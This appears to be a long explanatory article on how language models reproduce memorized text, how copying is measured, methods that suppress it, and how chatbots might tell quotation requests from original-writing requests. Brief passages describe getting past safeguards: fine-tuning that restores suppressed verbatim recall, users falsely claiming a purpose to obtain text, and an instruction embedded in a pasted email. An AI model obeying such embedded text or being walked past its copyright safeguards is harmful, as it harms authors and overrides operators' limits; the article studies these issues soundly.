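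The meaning of a very low copying rate depends on its denominator. *Mimir: A Sub-2B Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (August 2026) describes a small model trained on data its developers had permission to use. An audit with 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English found one match of 50 or more tokens in each of two comparisons and none in the others. The report gives one of these rates as 0.000056 percent, which is one match divided by the 1.8 million training documents in that part of the data. Divided by the number of prompts, the rate is about one in a thousand. That is still a good result, but the per-prompt rate matters more to users because it measures how often an answer contains copied text.

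Post-training may increase short matches with existing text while reducing long ones. Lu and colleagues found that chat models scored about 30 percent lower on the Creativity Index than their base models, which means more of their wording already existed online. *CopyBench* reports that near-exact copying of novels fell from 10.5 percent of tests with the base model Llama 3 70B to 0.2 percent with its chat version. A plausible explanation is that chat models use a narrower range of common phrases but are less likely to continue a memorized page. The two studies used different models and texts, so this is a guess. If it is right, a developer could improve one measure while making the other worse.

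### Copied plots and characters

A story can also take its plot and characters from a novel without repeating its sentences, and this too can infringe copyright. *CopyBench* was an early attempt to measure this kind of copying. To test for verbatim copying, Chen and colleagues gave models 200 words from one of 16 novels and compared the next 50 words the models wrote with the original. To test for copied plots and characters, they used study-guide summaries of 118 novels. They listed around 20 events from each summary, gave a model the beginning of a story based on one of them, and asked for an original story. A story counted as copying if it contained more than five of the listed events or more than three characters from the novel, not counting characters named in the prompt.

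| Model | Near-exact text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters, so a provider that checks only for matching words would have seen an improvement. The event figures are approximate, because another language model decided whether each event was in the story, and human annotators agreed with only 68 percent of the events it reported. The prompts also steered the models towards particular novels, so the rates would probably be lower for a user who just asks for a story about a lighthouse.

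### Matches that are nobody's fault

A match doesn't establish that anyone did anything wrong, or even that the model memorized the text. For example, two of the runs that Aerni and colleagues found each add 50 characters to the overlap rate. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which many people have written independently, while GPT-4o wrote "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f…", which appears on only a handful of web pages.

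Some legal text matches training data because it needs to be repeated exactly. Anyone who distributes software under the MIT licence, a common free-software licence, must include its text, and rewording it could change its meaning. Barmina and colleagues examined long matches in text that Comma generated without a prompt, and about half were licences or code. In other tests, a model given an academic sentence sometimes continued with a standard open-access notice. Few people would call that plagiarism, but a notice attached to the wrong article could mislead readers about what they may copy.

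Ignoring any phrase that occurs many times in the corpus would exclude clichés, but it would also hide some of the text that models copy most, because repetition makes models memorize a passage. A famous poem, for example, may be on more websites than a cliché. In the Common Pile, the English corpus used to train Comma, the openings of long matches typically occurred between 10 and 149 times, depending on the model and prompt.

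Correctly marked quotations also produce matches. Cooper and colleagues needed a book that Llama 3.1 could not have memorized, to compare with *The Hunger Games*. They chose *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the same series, but it repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had memorized. They had to remove such passages before using the book. A detector that did not separate quotations from the surrounding text would count Suzanne Collins's quotations from Poe as evidence of whether the model had memorized her own prose.

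Text from the prompt is easier to exclude, provided the detector has the prompt. If a user pastes in a famous remark and asks for an essay about it, the essay will repeat the remark. Aerni and colleagues subtracted the longest run of text that a match shared with the prompt. A teacher who sees only the finished essay can't make that correction.

A model can even complete a passage that its training data never contained in exactly that form. Earlier work had found such completions, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) followed up with a test on 1,000 sequences that a small model had memorized. The researchers removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model to see whether it could still complete the sequences. Cooper and colleagues object that this kind of work doesn't account for near-copies left in the data, such as a version with different punctuation. A model that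 learned a passage from a near-copy has still memorized it in any sense an author would care about, so these experiments are a weak argument against treating long matches as evidence of memorization.

### Where to set the threshold

A longer minimum length removes most coincidences. Cooper and colleagues' test on Wikipedia showed that predictable prose could account for about a quarter of ten-token matches. At 50 tokens, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.74 percent of passages from its training data and one of 5,000 passages thought to be unseen, which turned out to have been in the training data. Short outputs can also match by coincidence. Many of the complete outputs that Barmina and colleagues found in the training data were phrases like "Thank you!". When they required at least 50 tokens, no such outputs remained for DFM Decoder with everyday English prompts.

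But a strict threshold also misses real copying. The widow's sentence counts as copying under a 50-character rule but not under an 11-word or 50-token rule. Those two stricter rules would also miss Alex Preston's borrowings from the *Guardian*, and a threshold short enough to catch them would flag many innocent reviews. No single length separates copying from coincidence. A long threshold is better for estimating how much a model has memorized, since few of its matches are accidental. A writer checking one article before publication can use a short one, because she can look at each match herself.

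### What a detector needs besides the words

The length of a match doesn't separate quotation from copying. Lu and colleagues had to make that distinction because famous speeches and poems are all over the web, often in other people's quotations, and would otherwise have scored close to zero for creativity. They removed pages that reproduced each work. Where the overlap was moderate, they had Llama 2 Chat decide whether a page quoted the work, using worked examples as a guide. In one example, an essay quotes the phrase "old man who fished alone" from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, and the correct answer is that it contains a quotation. In another, a parody begins with the same ten words as the novel but moves the old man to a lobster boat in Maine, and the correct answer is that it doesn't contain a quotation, even though its match is longer.

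Lu and colleagues used this method to clean a corpus, not to judge chatbots. A detector for chatbot answers would also need to check whether the user requested the copied words, whether they are marked as a quotation and whether the named source is right.

*Marking* is the easiest to check. Software can look for quotation marks, indented blocks and phrases such as "the novel begins". It will make mistakes, because dialogue in a story also has quotation marks, so a copied line of it can look like a quotation.

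Attribution has to be correct as well as present. When Aerni and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a news article about the founding of OpenAI, it attributed a sentence from the company's launch statement to Elon Musk. In another answer to the same prompt, it credited the company. Both answers had quotation marks and a named source, so a detector would have to compare the name with the original document. An index like infini-gram can retrieve pages that contain the words, but for a popular quotation most of those pages will be copies, and some will name the wrong person.

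The user's request is usually the best evidence of whether they wanted a quotation, but the answer doesn't include it. A provider has the conversation and can search its own training data. An outside researcher usually has access to neither, and a reader who comes across a sentence from the answer in a magazine has only that sentence.

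## Methods that suppress memorized text

To make its chatbot copy less, a provider can change the training data, the training procedure, the finished model or the way the model picks its words. Researchers usually judge these methods by how much memorized text still comes out and how well the model does at other tasks. On most of their tests, a correctly recited poem would count as a failure even if the user had asked for it. Few published evaluations separately measure how each method affects requested quotations.

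### Before and during training

Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data. This greatly reduces memorization, much of which is caused by repetition, as the tenfold difference in Xiong and colleagues' survey showed. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, present deduplication as the practical alternative to differential privacy, a training method that provably limits the influence of any one document but produced worse models. They also warn that a model can still memorize a passage that occurs only once. Deduplication can also miss near-copies, since the same news article may appear on fifty sites with different headlines and advertisements.

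The passages people ask for are often the ones with the most copies in the training data. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) lists a memorized Bible verse that occurs 175 times. If a developer deleted all but one copy of that verse or of the Gettysburg Address, the model would probably quote it less reliably. Deleting only whole duplicate documents would do less damage, because famous lines would survive as quotations inside other texts.

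A developer can also keep the data and change what the model learns from it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Suppose that each word is one token and that the training software drops about one in four. In the sentence about the widow, it might drop the three words in brackets:

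> The widow kept his **[letters]** in a biscuit **[tin]** under the loose **[kitchen]** floorboard.

The model still reads "letters" when it learns to predict "in", but training on this sentence never raises the probability of "letters" after "kept his". In symbols, the goldfish loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where *G*ᵢ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens that count. When the model later tries to reproduce the sentence, it has to guess the missing words. It might well write "money" instead of "letters", as the chatbot did in the earlier example, which would still leave a near-copy.

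The same tokens have to be dropped each time a sentence appears, or the model would eventually learn all of them. Hans and colleagues choose them with a hash function, which turns the preceding tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. If the number falls below a threshold, the next token is dropped. The hash uses the previous 13 tokens, because a short context would also erase ordinary knowledge. With seven words of context, for example, the model might never learn that "Power" follows "the Los Angeles Department of Water and".

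"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles to provoke memorization. The model memorized 84 of the articles with the ordinary loss and none when a quarter of the tokens were excluded from the loss. It still reproduced sequences of words, not necessarily consecutive, that were about twice as long as those from a model that had never seen the articles. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The method requires more training, because the model must process 26.7 billion tokens for 20 billion to count toward the loss.

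The effect grows with the length of the passage. Hans and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns each memorized token a probability of 0.999 and so reproduces 256 tokens without error 77 percent of the time. If training dropped every third token and the model guesses those with a probability of 0.95, its success rate for 256 tokens falls to about 1 percent. For 16 tokens, the rate is still 75 percent. By the same arithmetic, the model would correctly reproduce a critic's 40-word quotation, or roughly 53 tokens, about 39 percent of the time. This figure is too high, because the next word in a novel is seldom so easy to guess.

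Developers have since used much lighter versions. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) dropped only 2 percent of tokens. After 128 exposures to the test passages, an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on ROUGE-L for most of them, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4 and did no worse on benchmarks. *Apertus* reports using the same settings for its two main models, the larger with 70 billion parameters, so the method is practical for large models.

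The test passages in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* came from Project Gutenberg, so the models trained with goldfish loss had learned not to recite books that are mostly in the public domain. Hans and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to documents from high-risk sources, which would still let models learn to quote Lincoln. It wouldn't help the critic quote a modern novel, because developers would treat the novel as high-risk.

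### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain texts. Retraining without them would do this properly, but it costs too much to repeat for every complaint. Gradient ascent, the simplest substitute, runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted texts, changing the weights to make each next token less probable. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and it can wreck the model.

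Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It treats the unwanted text *x* as the rejected answer in preference training, with no preferred answer to set against it, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(x)}{f_{\text{original}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

where the fraction compares the text's probability under the new model and the old one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At first NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent, but the push weakens as the text becomes less probable. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it has dropped to less than a fifth of its initial strength once the passage is ten billion times less probable than before. That sounds drastic, but over 200 tokens it means cutting the probability of each by only about 11 percent.

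In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models from 2023. In one experiment, they trained a model on the *Harry Potter* books and a fan encyclopedia about them, then tried to remove the books and keep the encyclopedia. They gave the model the beginning of a passage from the books and used ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the original. They also asked it questions about the encyclopedia.

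| Model | Match with the books | Knowledge of the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with more training on the encyclopedia | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO kept close to the old model on the encyclopedia | 17.0 | 44.6 |

A score of zero in the first column suggests that the method damaged the model, because the retrained model was never trained on the books and still scored 14.3 through chance matches of common words. A model whose output shares nothing with the original has probably stopped producing English, and the zeros in the second column also suggest this. The most usable NPO variant lost a third of the model's knowledge of the encyclopedia. Damage also increased with the amount of text removed and with each of four successive removals, which is a problem for a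 provider that expects regular complaints.

Newer methods do much less damage to a model's general ability, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to the current effects of unlearning. *GROM* (2026) edits a few layers of the model once instead of retraining it in many small steps. On the *Harry Potter* test it reached an overall score of 76.2, compared with 70.8 for SimNPO, a later relative of NPO. Its knowledge score was 65.6, close to the original model's 66.9.

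Unlearning is supposed to remove a text's wording for everyone, so better unlearning doesn't help a user who wants a quotation. It can also make the model worse at quoting other texts. In the *ParaPO* experiments by Chen and colleagues, unlearning one collection of books cut Llama 3.1 8B's success at reciting public-domain books and poems from 26.5 to 17 percent, though it barely affected a Qwen model.

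### Blocking a match as the model writes

Ippolito and colleagues designed MemFree, which changes the decoding process without changing the model. Before adding each token, the software checks whether it would complete a sequence of, say, ten tokens that appears on a blocklist. If so, the software sets that token's probability to zero and the model generates a different one.

The list can cover the whole training set, so it has to be compact. MemFree stores it in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. Several hash functions turn each listed run into positions in the row, and the bits there are set to one. To look up a new run, the software checks the positions that the same functions give for it. If any bit is zero, the run is not on the list. If all are one, the run is probably on it, though other runs may have set those bits by chance. The filter therefore catches every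 listed run but occasionally blocks an unlisted one. For an 800-gigabyte training set, Ippolito and colleagues needed 1.6 gigabytes to store the ten-token runs that occurred more than once, and 40.5 gigabytes to store all ten-token runs.

Suppose a user asks for the sentence about the widow, the novel is on the list, and each word is again one token. The model writes "The widow kept his letters in a biscuit tin", which is nine words. The tenth, "under", would complete a listed run, so the software bars it and the model writes "beneath" instead. Every later run of ten words now includes "beneath", so nothing else triggers the filter:

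> The widow kept his letters in a biscuit tin beneath the loose kitchen floorboard.

When a user asks for an exact quotation, a filter that blocks individual tokens can produce a misquotation with no sign that anything is wrong. If the model reproduced the same sentence unprompted in a short story, the filter would make the same substitution but leave the rest of the copied text, so the story would still contain plagiarism.

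Ippolito and colleagues found that when a filter blocked exact matches, models still produced memorized text with changed punctuation, added spaces or misspelled words. They concluded that counting only exact matches had missed up to half of the memorized text. They also say their work does not distinguish harmful memorization from quoting a presidential speech perfectly.

An output filter checks the model's finished text and withholds anything that matches existing text too closely. By 2022, GitHub's Copilot, which suggests computer code, had an optional filter that compared each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub and hid suggestions that matched. Ippolito and colleagues showed that this filter missed copied code with translated variable names. A prose filter with the same limit would withhold a critic's 40-word quotation, which is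 about 220 characters long at 5.5 characters a word.

A withheld answer is still better for the critic than a misquotation, because she knows she has to look the passage up. If the model misquotes it, she might print the wrong word, "beneath", in her review.

### Comparing the methods

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) built CoTaEval, a benchmark for comparing such methods. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on CNN articles until it had memorized them, then gave it the start of each article and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. They also asked it factual questions about the articles, since copyright doesn't protect facts and a good method should preserve the model's knowledge of them. Their *win rate* is the chance that the model copies less under a given method than under another chosen at random, averaged over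 eight measures of similarity.

| Method | Win rate against copying | Score on factual questions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning by preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 1.00 |

MemFree did badly partly because five of the eight measures count near-copies. It did much better in a second test, where a larger Llama 2 model copied from articles in its prompt. MemFree's win rate there was 62.8 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for a system prompt. In the first test, the model copied least after unlearning by preference optimization, but its score for general conversation fell by half.

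R-CAD looks up the blocked article and subtracts its influence from the model's predictions, which makes generation take nearly twice as long. It preserved the model's score on factual questions only because those questions had not triggered it. When Wei and colleagues made sure it found the right article, the score fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

CoTaEval tests whether a model can still state a fact from a protected article, but not whether it can quote a sentence from one. A method could therefore score perfectly and still be useless to a critic who needs quotations. The benchmark dates from 2024 and its models are several generations old, so its ranking of methods matters less today than the kinds of damage it found.

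### Combining two models

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, avoid checking for matches at all. They divide the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, train a separate model on each half, and combine the two models' predictions for every token:

$$\log p(y_t) = \alpha_t \log p^{(1)}(y_t) + \beta_t \log p^{(2)}(y_t) + \gamma_t$$

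The last term only makes the probabilities add up to one. The two weights, α and β, change as the answer grows. If the words so far are much more probable under the first model than under the second, the method, CP-Fuse, shifts weight to the second. A memorized passage from a novel is probable under only one model, so weight soon shifts to the other and the answer departs from the passage.

To test CP-Fuse, researchers trained two Llama 2 models on 3,000 short stories each until both could recite them. Among the 5 percent of answers that copied the most, the longest exact match with the training stories averaged 1,316 characters for one of the models alone, 64 with MemFree and 28 with CP-Fuse. On a five-point scale for fluency, CP-Fuse matched the unprotected model at 2.17, while MemFree scored 1.70. MemFree also broke computer programs by altering variable names. With CP-Fuse, the provider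 pays to run two models for every answer.

The method also depends on separating the works, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge. The web is full of quotations from *Harry Potter*, so keeping the first chapter out of one half of the training data would mean finding every blog post that repeats it.

Unlike the other methods, CP-Fuse suppresses text only if just one of its two models has memorized it. A provider could therefore put the Gettysburg Address and other public-domain texts in both halves of the training data, and the combined model should still be able to recite them. Abad and colleagues didn't test this, since they treated every training text as protected. This wouldn't help the critic, because her novel would still be in only one half.

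### Steering the model's internal state

Steering changes some of the numbers a model computes as it processes text, called activations, without changing its weights. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, tried it on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They picked internal features at random, such as one associated with cats and another with Shakespeare, and steered the activations towards or away from them with varying strength.

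The steering experiments tested memorization by asking for the first few lines of a named book. The 40 books included *Pride and Prejudice* and *Moby Dick*, which are in the public domain, so a good result often meant that the model had failed to answer a legitimate request. Strong steering reduced recall whichever feature was used, but it also nearly doubled perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, and lowered paraphrasing scores even in the best case. With the cat feature turned up, the model answered a request for the opening of *Harry Potter* with a remark about the word "meow". Since strong steering worked with any feature, the most likely explanation is that it disrupted the model in general and exact recall was among the first abilities to suffer.

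A more selective version appeared a year later. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question. For each token they compute

$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models predict "is", so ω is near zero for that word. Only the model that has memorized the number predicts its digits, so ω is large for them. Zhang and colleagues use these differences to find the activation pattern associated with recall, then apply a correction only when that pattern is strong.

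On Pythia 6.9B, the share of test passages that the model completed exactly fell from 89 to 7 percent, but perplexity on other text worsened considerably, from 19.5 to 29.2. The method was also less effective on text repeated many times in training. A Qwen model's exact reproduction of personal records fell from 77 to 1 percent for records it had seen three times, but only from 100 to 84 percent for those it had seen eight times. The method might therefore fail to suppress a much-quoted speech or the chorus of a hit song.

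The correction responds to signs that the model is recalling exact words, and a model quoting accurately from memory will show the same signs.

### The critic and the short story

Suppose again that the same 40 words of a novel appear in an answer to a critic and, unrequested, in a new story. An output filter with a limit of 150 characters withholds both passages, and one with a limit of 300 lets both through. Unlearning the novel removes the words from both outputs. MemFree changes roughly every tenth word, or about four words in each passage. These methods take a string of text or a list of works as input, and neither includes the user's purpose.

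A system prompt is a partial exception, because the model reads it together with the request and could in principle treat legitimate quotation differently from regurgitation. The prompts that Wei and colleagues tested mostly told the model not to violate copyright, and it sometimes copied anyway.

The provider can't verify anyone's purpose, but it may not need to, because most lawful quotations from modern works are short and the copying that costs authors money is mostly long. A rule that allows up to 60 consecutive words from works on a protected list, and any amount from other works, would correctly handle the first three of the five cases. The user asking for the Gettysburg Address would get all of it, the user asking for a current song would get a few lines, and the critic would get her 40 words.

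The law itself sometimes uses length limits. Abad and colleagues refer to a legal threshold of 160 characters, which does appear in German law. Under a 2021 statute on platforms such as YouTube, an upload that uses no more than 160 characters of a text can qualify as a minor use, which the platform should presume to be lawful rather than block automatically. That presumption can be rebutted, and other conditions apply. The statute also lets users who need to quote more flag the upload as legally permitted. Google's limits on book snippets also helped it win in court, even though it didn't know why people were searching.

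A limit on quotation length will wrongly block or allow some passages near the cutoff. The limit also has to depend on the length of the work, because sixty words are a trivial part of a novel but nearly a third of a 200-word song. A musicologist who needs a complete lyric won't get it. The list of works the limit covers has to differ between countries because copyright terms do, and the provider still has to count quoted words across conversations.

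Even so, a limit of this kind probably approximates copyright law tolerably well, and much better than blocking every run of ten tokens does. It does far worse by the scholarly standard. It allows the short story to include 40 unmarked words from the novel, just as it allows the critic to use them. It also doesn't apply to a student's essay that contains a whole page of Dickens, because Dickens isn't on the list.

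A model can also retain text that safeguards keep out of its answers. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, ICML machine-learning conference, 2026) found that fine-tuning restored long verbatim recall of copyrighted books in commercial models with such safeguards. In the OpenAI case, the Munich court reasoned that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics. Under that reasoning, a provider with an excellent output filter could still be infringing.

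## What counts as a request to quote

Most suppression methods treat a passage the same way no matter who asks for it. To quote 40 words for a critic but keep the same words out of a short story, a chatbot has to tell the two requests apart. It also has to recognize when it is producing someone else's words, which is probably harder.

### A definition and five prompts

A user is asking for a quotation when only the words of an existing text would satisfy them. For example, someone who asks for the Gettysburg Address wouldn't accept a new speech on the same theme. But many different stories would satisfy a user who wants one about a lighthouse, so they haven't asked for a paragraph from a published novel.

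This definition doesn't depend on the user's purpose. A trader who wants lyrics to print on T-shirts intends to quote, as does a musicologist. The amount requested does matter, because a user who asks for the first line of a poem hasn't asked for the rest of it.

| Prompt | Does the user want existing words? | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me the exact words of the Gettysburg Address" | Yes, explicitly | The speech, naming the version |
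| "Find an epigraph for our wedding programme" | Yes, by implication | A short quotation with its author |
| "Write something like the opening of *Moby-Dick*" | Unclear | A new opening, with an offer to quote Melville's |
| "Write a new story about a lighthouse" | No | New prose |
| "I'm reviewing this novel. Quote the paragraph about the biscuit tin" | Yes, explicitly, for a purpose nobody can check | A short excerpt with its author |

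The wedding request contains no word like "quote" or "exact", but an epigraph is by definition a quotation. If the couple had asked for "a verse" instead, they might have wanted a poem written for them. Attribution matters more here than in the first prompt, because the couple won't know where the words come from unless the chatbot tells them.

The *Moby-Dick* prompt could come from a student practising pastiche or from somebody who half remembers the book. When a request is unclear like this, new wording is the safer default, because a user who wanted Melville's opening will notice at once and ask again, while a user who wanted something new may not recognise Melville's and may publish it. Once the user has clearly asked for an existing text, exact wording is safer. A programmer who requests the MIT licence, for example, is unlikely to notice if the model lightly rewords it.

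The reviewer's prompt is as clearly a request to quote as the first one. Only her reason is uncertain. If a model treated that as uncertainty about what she wants, it might give her a paraphrase, which would be no use to her.

### What the model can observe

The model receives the wording of the prompt, the task it belongs to, the earlier conversation and any text the user has pasted in. In some products it also receives notes from past conversations. The operator, a business that builds a product on the model, may add instructions. The model can't observe what the user will do with the answer, whether they are telling the truth or whether they hold a licence. It can often work out copyright status from the author's dates, but this also depends on which country's law applies.

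OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has rules for weighing such evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the current edition, dated October 29, 2026, has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the new edition with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), writes that OpenAI wants the model to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. A novelist who has spent a month collecting quotations from Dickens should therefore still get new prose when she asks for a new chapter.

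Mowshowitz also reports that the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and ask for clarification when needed. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For the *Moby-Dick* prompt, this favours writing a new opening and offering to quote the original. A clarifying question would also work, but it would delay the answer, and most users could correct a wrong guess in a few words.

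Quoted text, images and tool outputs can contain what looks like a request, but in an earlier edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave them no authority unless a higher instruction delegated it. If a user pastes in an email that contains the sentence "please reproduce chapter one in full" and asks for a summary, the user has not requested the chapter. Under the same edition, a later instruction replaced a conflicting earlier one at the same level, but the model was to assume that earlier context still applied when this was plausible. A student who begins by saying that everything must be original, and ten messages later asks for "a good first line", is probably still asking for an original one.

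### How much a stated purpose is worth

A user can type "I'm a critic" at no cost, and the provider can't check it. How far the claim should change anyone's mind depends on how much more often critics make it than other people do. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{critic}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{critic})}{P(\text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{critic})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{other})}$$

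A stated purpose loses value as evidence when a model rewards it too generously. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a passage from a novel, and 50 of them are critics. If 40 of the critics mention their work and 95 of the other 950 people falsely claim to be critics, about 30 percent of the claims are true. Critics make up only 5 percent of the whole group, so the claim is real evidence. But if users discover that making the claim gets them the text, half of the 950 may start making it, and the share of true claims falls to about 8 percent.

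Librarians nevertheless routinely act on such statements, and the law lets them. Under section 42A of Britain's copyright act, a librarian at a nonprofit library may copy one article from a journal issue, or a reasonable proportion of a book, for a reader who declares in writing that it is for private study or noncommercial research. The librarian may rely on the declaration unless she knows it is false in some important respect, and a reader who lies becomes liable for the infringement. American law has a similar exception for libraries that have no notice that the copy is for another purpose, and neither country expects the librarian to check how the reader uses it.

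The comparison supports relying on a stated purpose, but only for limited amounts, since neither exception ordinarily lets a reader get a copy of a whole novel that is still on sale. The reader also signs a declaration and risks something by lying, whereas a chatbot user may be anonymous. (Courts have not settled whether a commercial provider may rely on a user's purpose at all.) An editor has better evidence than a reader's declaration or a user's word, because she sees the finished review with the quotation in it. A critic who pastes her draft into the conversation gives the model similar evidence. She could have faked the draft, but that takes more effort than stating a purpose, and the draft also shows which sentence needs the quotation.

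*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should think and behave, suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that works best across the whole group. The critic's 40 words are an easy case, because even if most people who claim to be reviewing the novel are lying, each of them gets only a few sentences that don't replace the book. With a full chapter, the liars get something they would otherwise have had to pay for. A stated purpose should therefore matter most for requests of middling length, since a model can supply one sentence without asking why and shouldn't supply a whole modern novel whatever the user claims.

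### When the operator and the user disagree

OpenAI ranked instructions in five levels: root rules, which nobody can override, then its own system-level rules, developers (its word for operators), users, and finally guidelines. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the current edition. An operator can therefore narrow what a user may request. If the operator of a school's homework tool tells the model never to supply passages from set texts, the model should refuse a pupil's request for a page of Dickens, even though the page is in the public domain. It should tell the pupil that it can't quote the book there, so that he can look for it elsewhere, rather than give him a vague or altered passage, which would leave him worse off than a refusal.

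A request may also conflict with only the spirit of an instruction. Suppose an advertising agency's system prompt asks for "original copy", and an employee wants to use a line from a recent film in a slogan. The agency presumably wants to avoid using other people's text without a licence, so the request conflicts with the instruction's intent, even though a marked quotation might satisfy its wording because the rest of the copy would be new. Under OpenAI's rules, a request doesn't apply if it conflicts with the implied intent of a higher-level instruction, so the model should decline to put the line in the slogan and explain why. The agency's instruction isn't relevant if the employee only wants to know what the character said.

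Operators can also try to get the model to reproduce more text. A lyrics website might state in its system prompt that it holds a licence for every song. The model can't verify this, just as it can't verify that a user is a critic, but the provider can, because the website is a customer with a contract. The provider should check the licence and change the setting itself. Otherwise, any operator could get the lyrics by falsely claiming to have a licence.

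Permission to quote is also different from an instruction to quote. If a literary magazine's system prompt allows passages from classic novels and a user asks for a new story, the model should follow the user's narrower request. The same applies to *ParaPO*'s system-prompt switch for recitation, because an operator's setting covers every conversation and the model can't infer from it what a particular user wants.

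### Published rules as definitions

OpenAI's rule on creators dates from the first Model Spec, in 2024. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes its requirement that the model "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful. OpenAI illustrated the rule with two requests, one for the lyrics of a song and one for the text of a paywalled article. In both, the user explicitly asks for existing text. The rule therefore depends on who owns the text, and an explicit request doesn't create an exception. Neither example involves a user who asked for something new and got someone else's sentences.

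The rule's rank matters as much as its wording. By February 2025 it was one of the Spec's platform rules, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed the platform level "root" and placed it above its own system messages, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A user can override a guideline by implication, as when a request for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. If the rule on creators were a guideline, the wedding couple's request might override it in the same way. At root level, neither the couple nor an operator could override it. Mowshowitz's comparison of the 2026 edition has no heading on copyright, so OpenAI probably left the rule largely unchanged.

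Anthropic's early public statements emphasized the user's conduct. In a copyright filing, Anthropic (2023) wrote of steps to "impede people from misusing Claude" to produce infringing text. That describes a user who tries to get a protected text, but not one who asks for an original song and receives an existing one.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to respect creators' rights and not help infringe them, while recognizing that analysis, brief quotation and parody are mostly legitimate. This is closer to the law of quotation than OpenAI's 2024 examples are, because it refers to both the kind of use and the amount. It sets no numerical limit, so Claude has to judge what counts as brief.

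Some of Claude's instructions have been far more specific. Anthropic publishes the general system prompts for its chat app, but in 2025 it left out the instructions for tools such as web search. Those instructions leaked, and the programmer Simon Willison described them in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025). Claude could quote search results only once per answer, using fewer than 15 words and quotation marks, and could never reproduce song lyrics. A model can follow such rules without knowing anything about the user. If Claude had found the critic's 40 words on the web, it could have quoted fewer than 15 of them under these rules.

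Providers of general-purpose AI models can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's copyright chapter, finished in July 2025, commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against output that reproduces protected training content "in an infringing manner". They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service, with a lighter duty for open-source models. Signing the code doesn't amount to complying with copyright law, and courts still decide what counts as infringement.

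The drafters tried several other definitions first. *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the changes. It was published by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and took part in the consultations. Early proposals targeted output too similar to existing works, first in finished products and then in the models themselves. COMMUNIA objected that the product-level version would in effect require output filters and endanger users' fundamental rights. The third draft turned to memorization. As quoted in Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, it covered memorized content only if a model "repeatedly" produced infringing output from it. The drafters then dropped memorization too, because it is a technical term with no legal definition.

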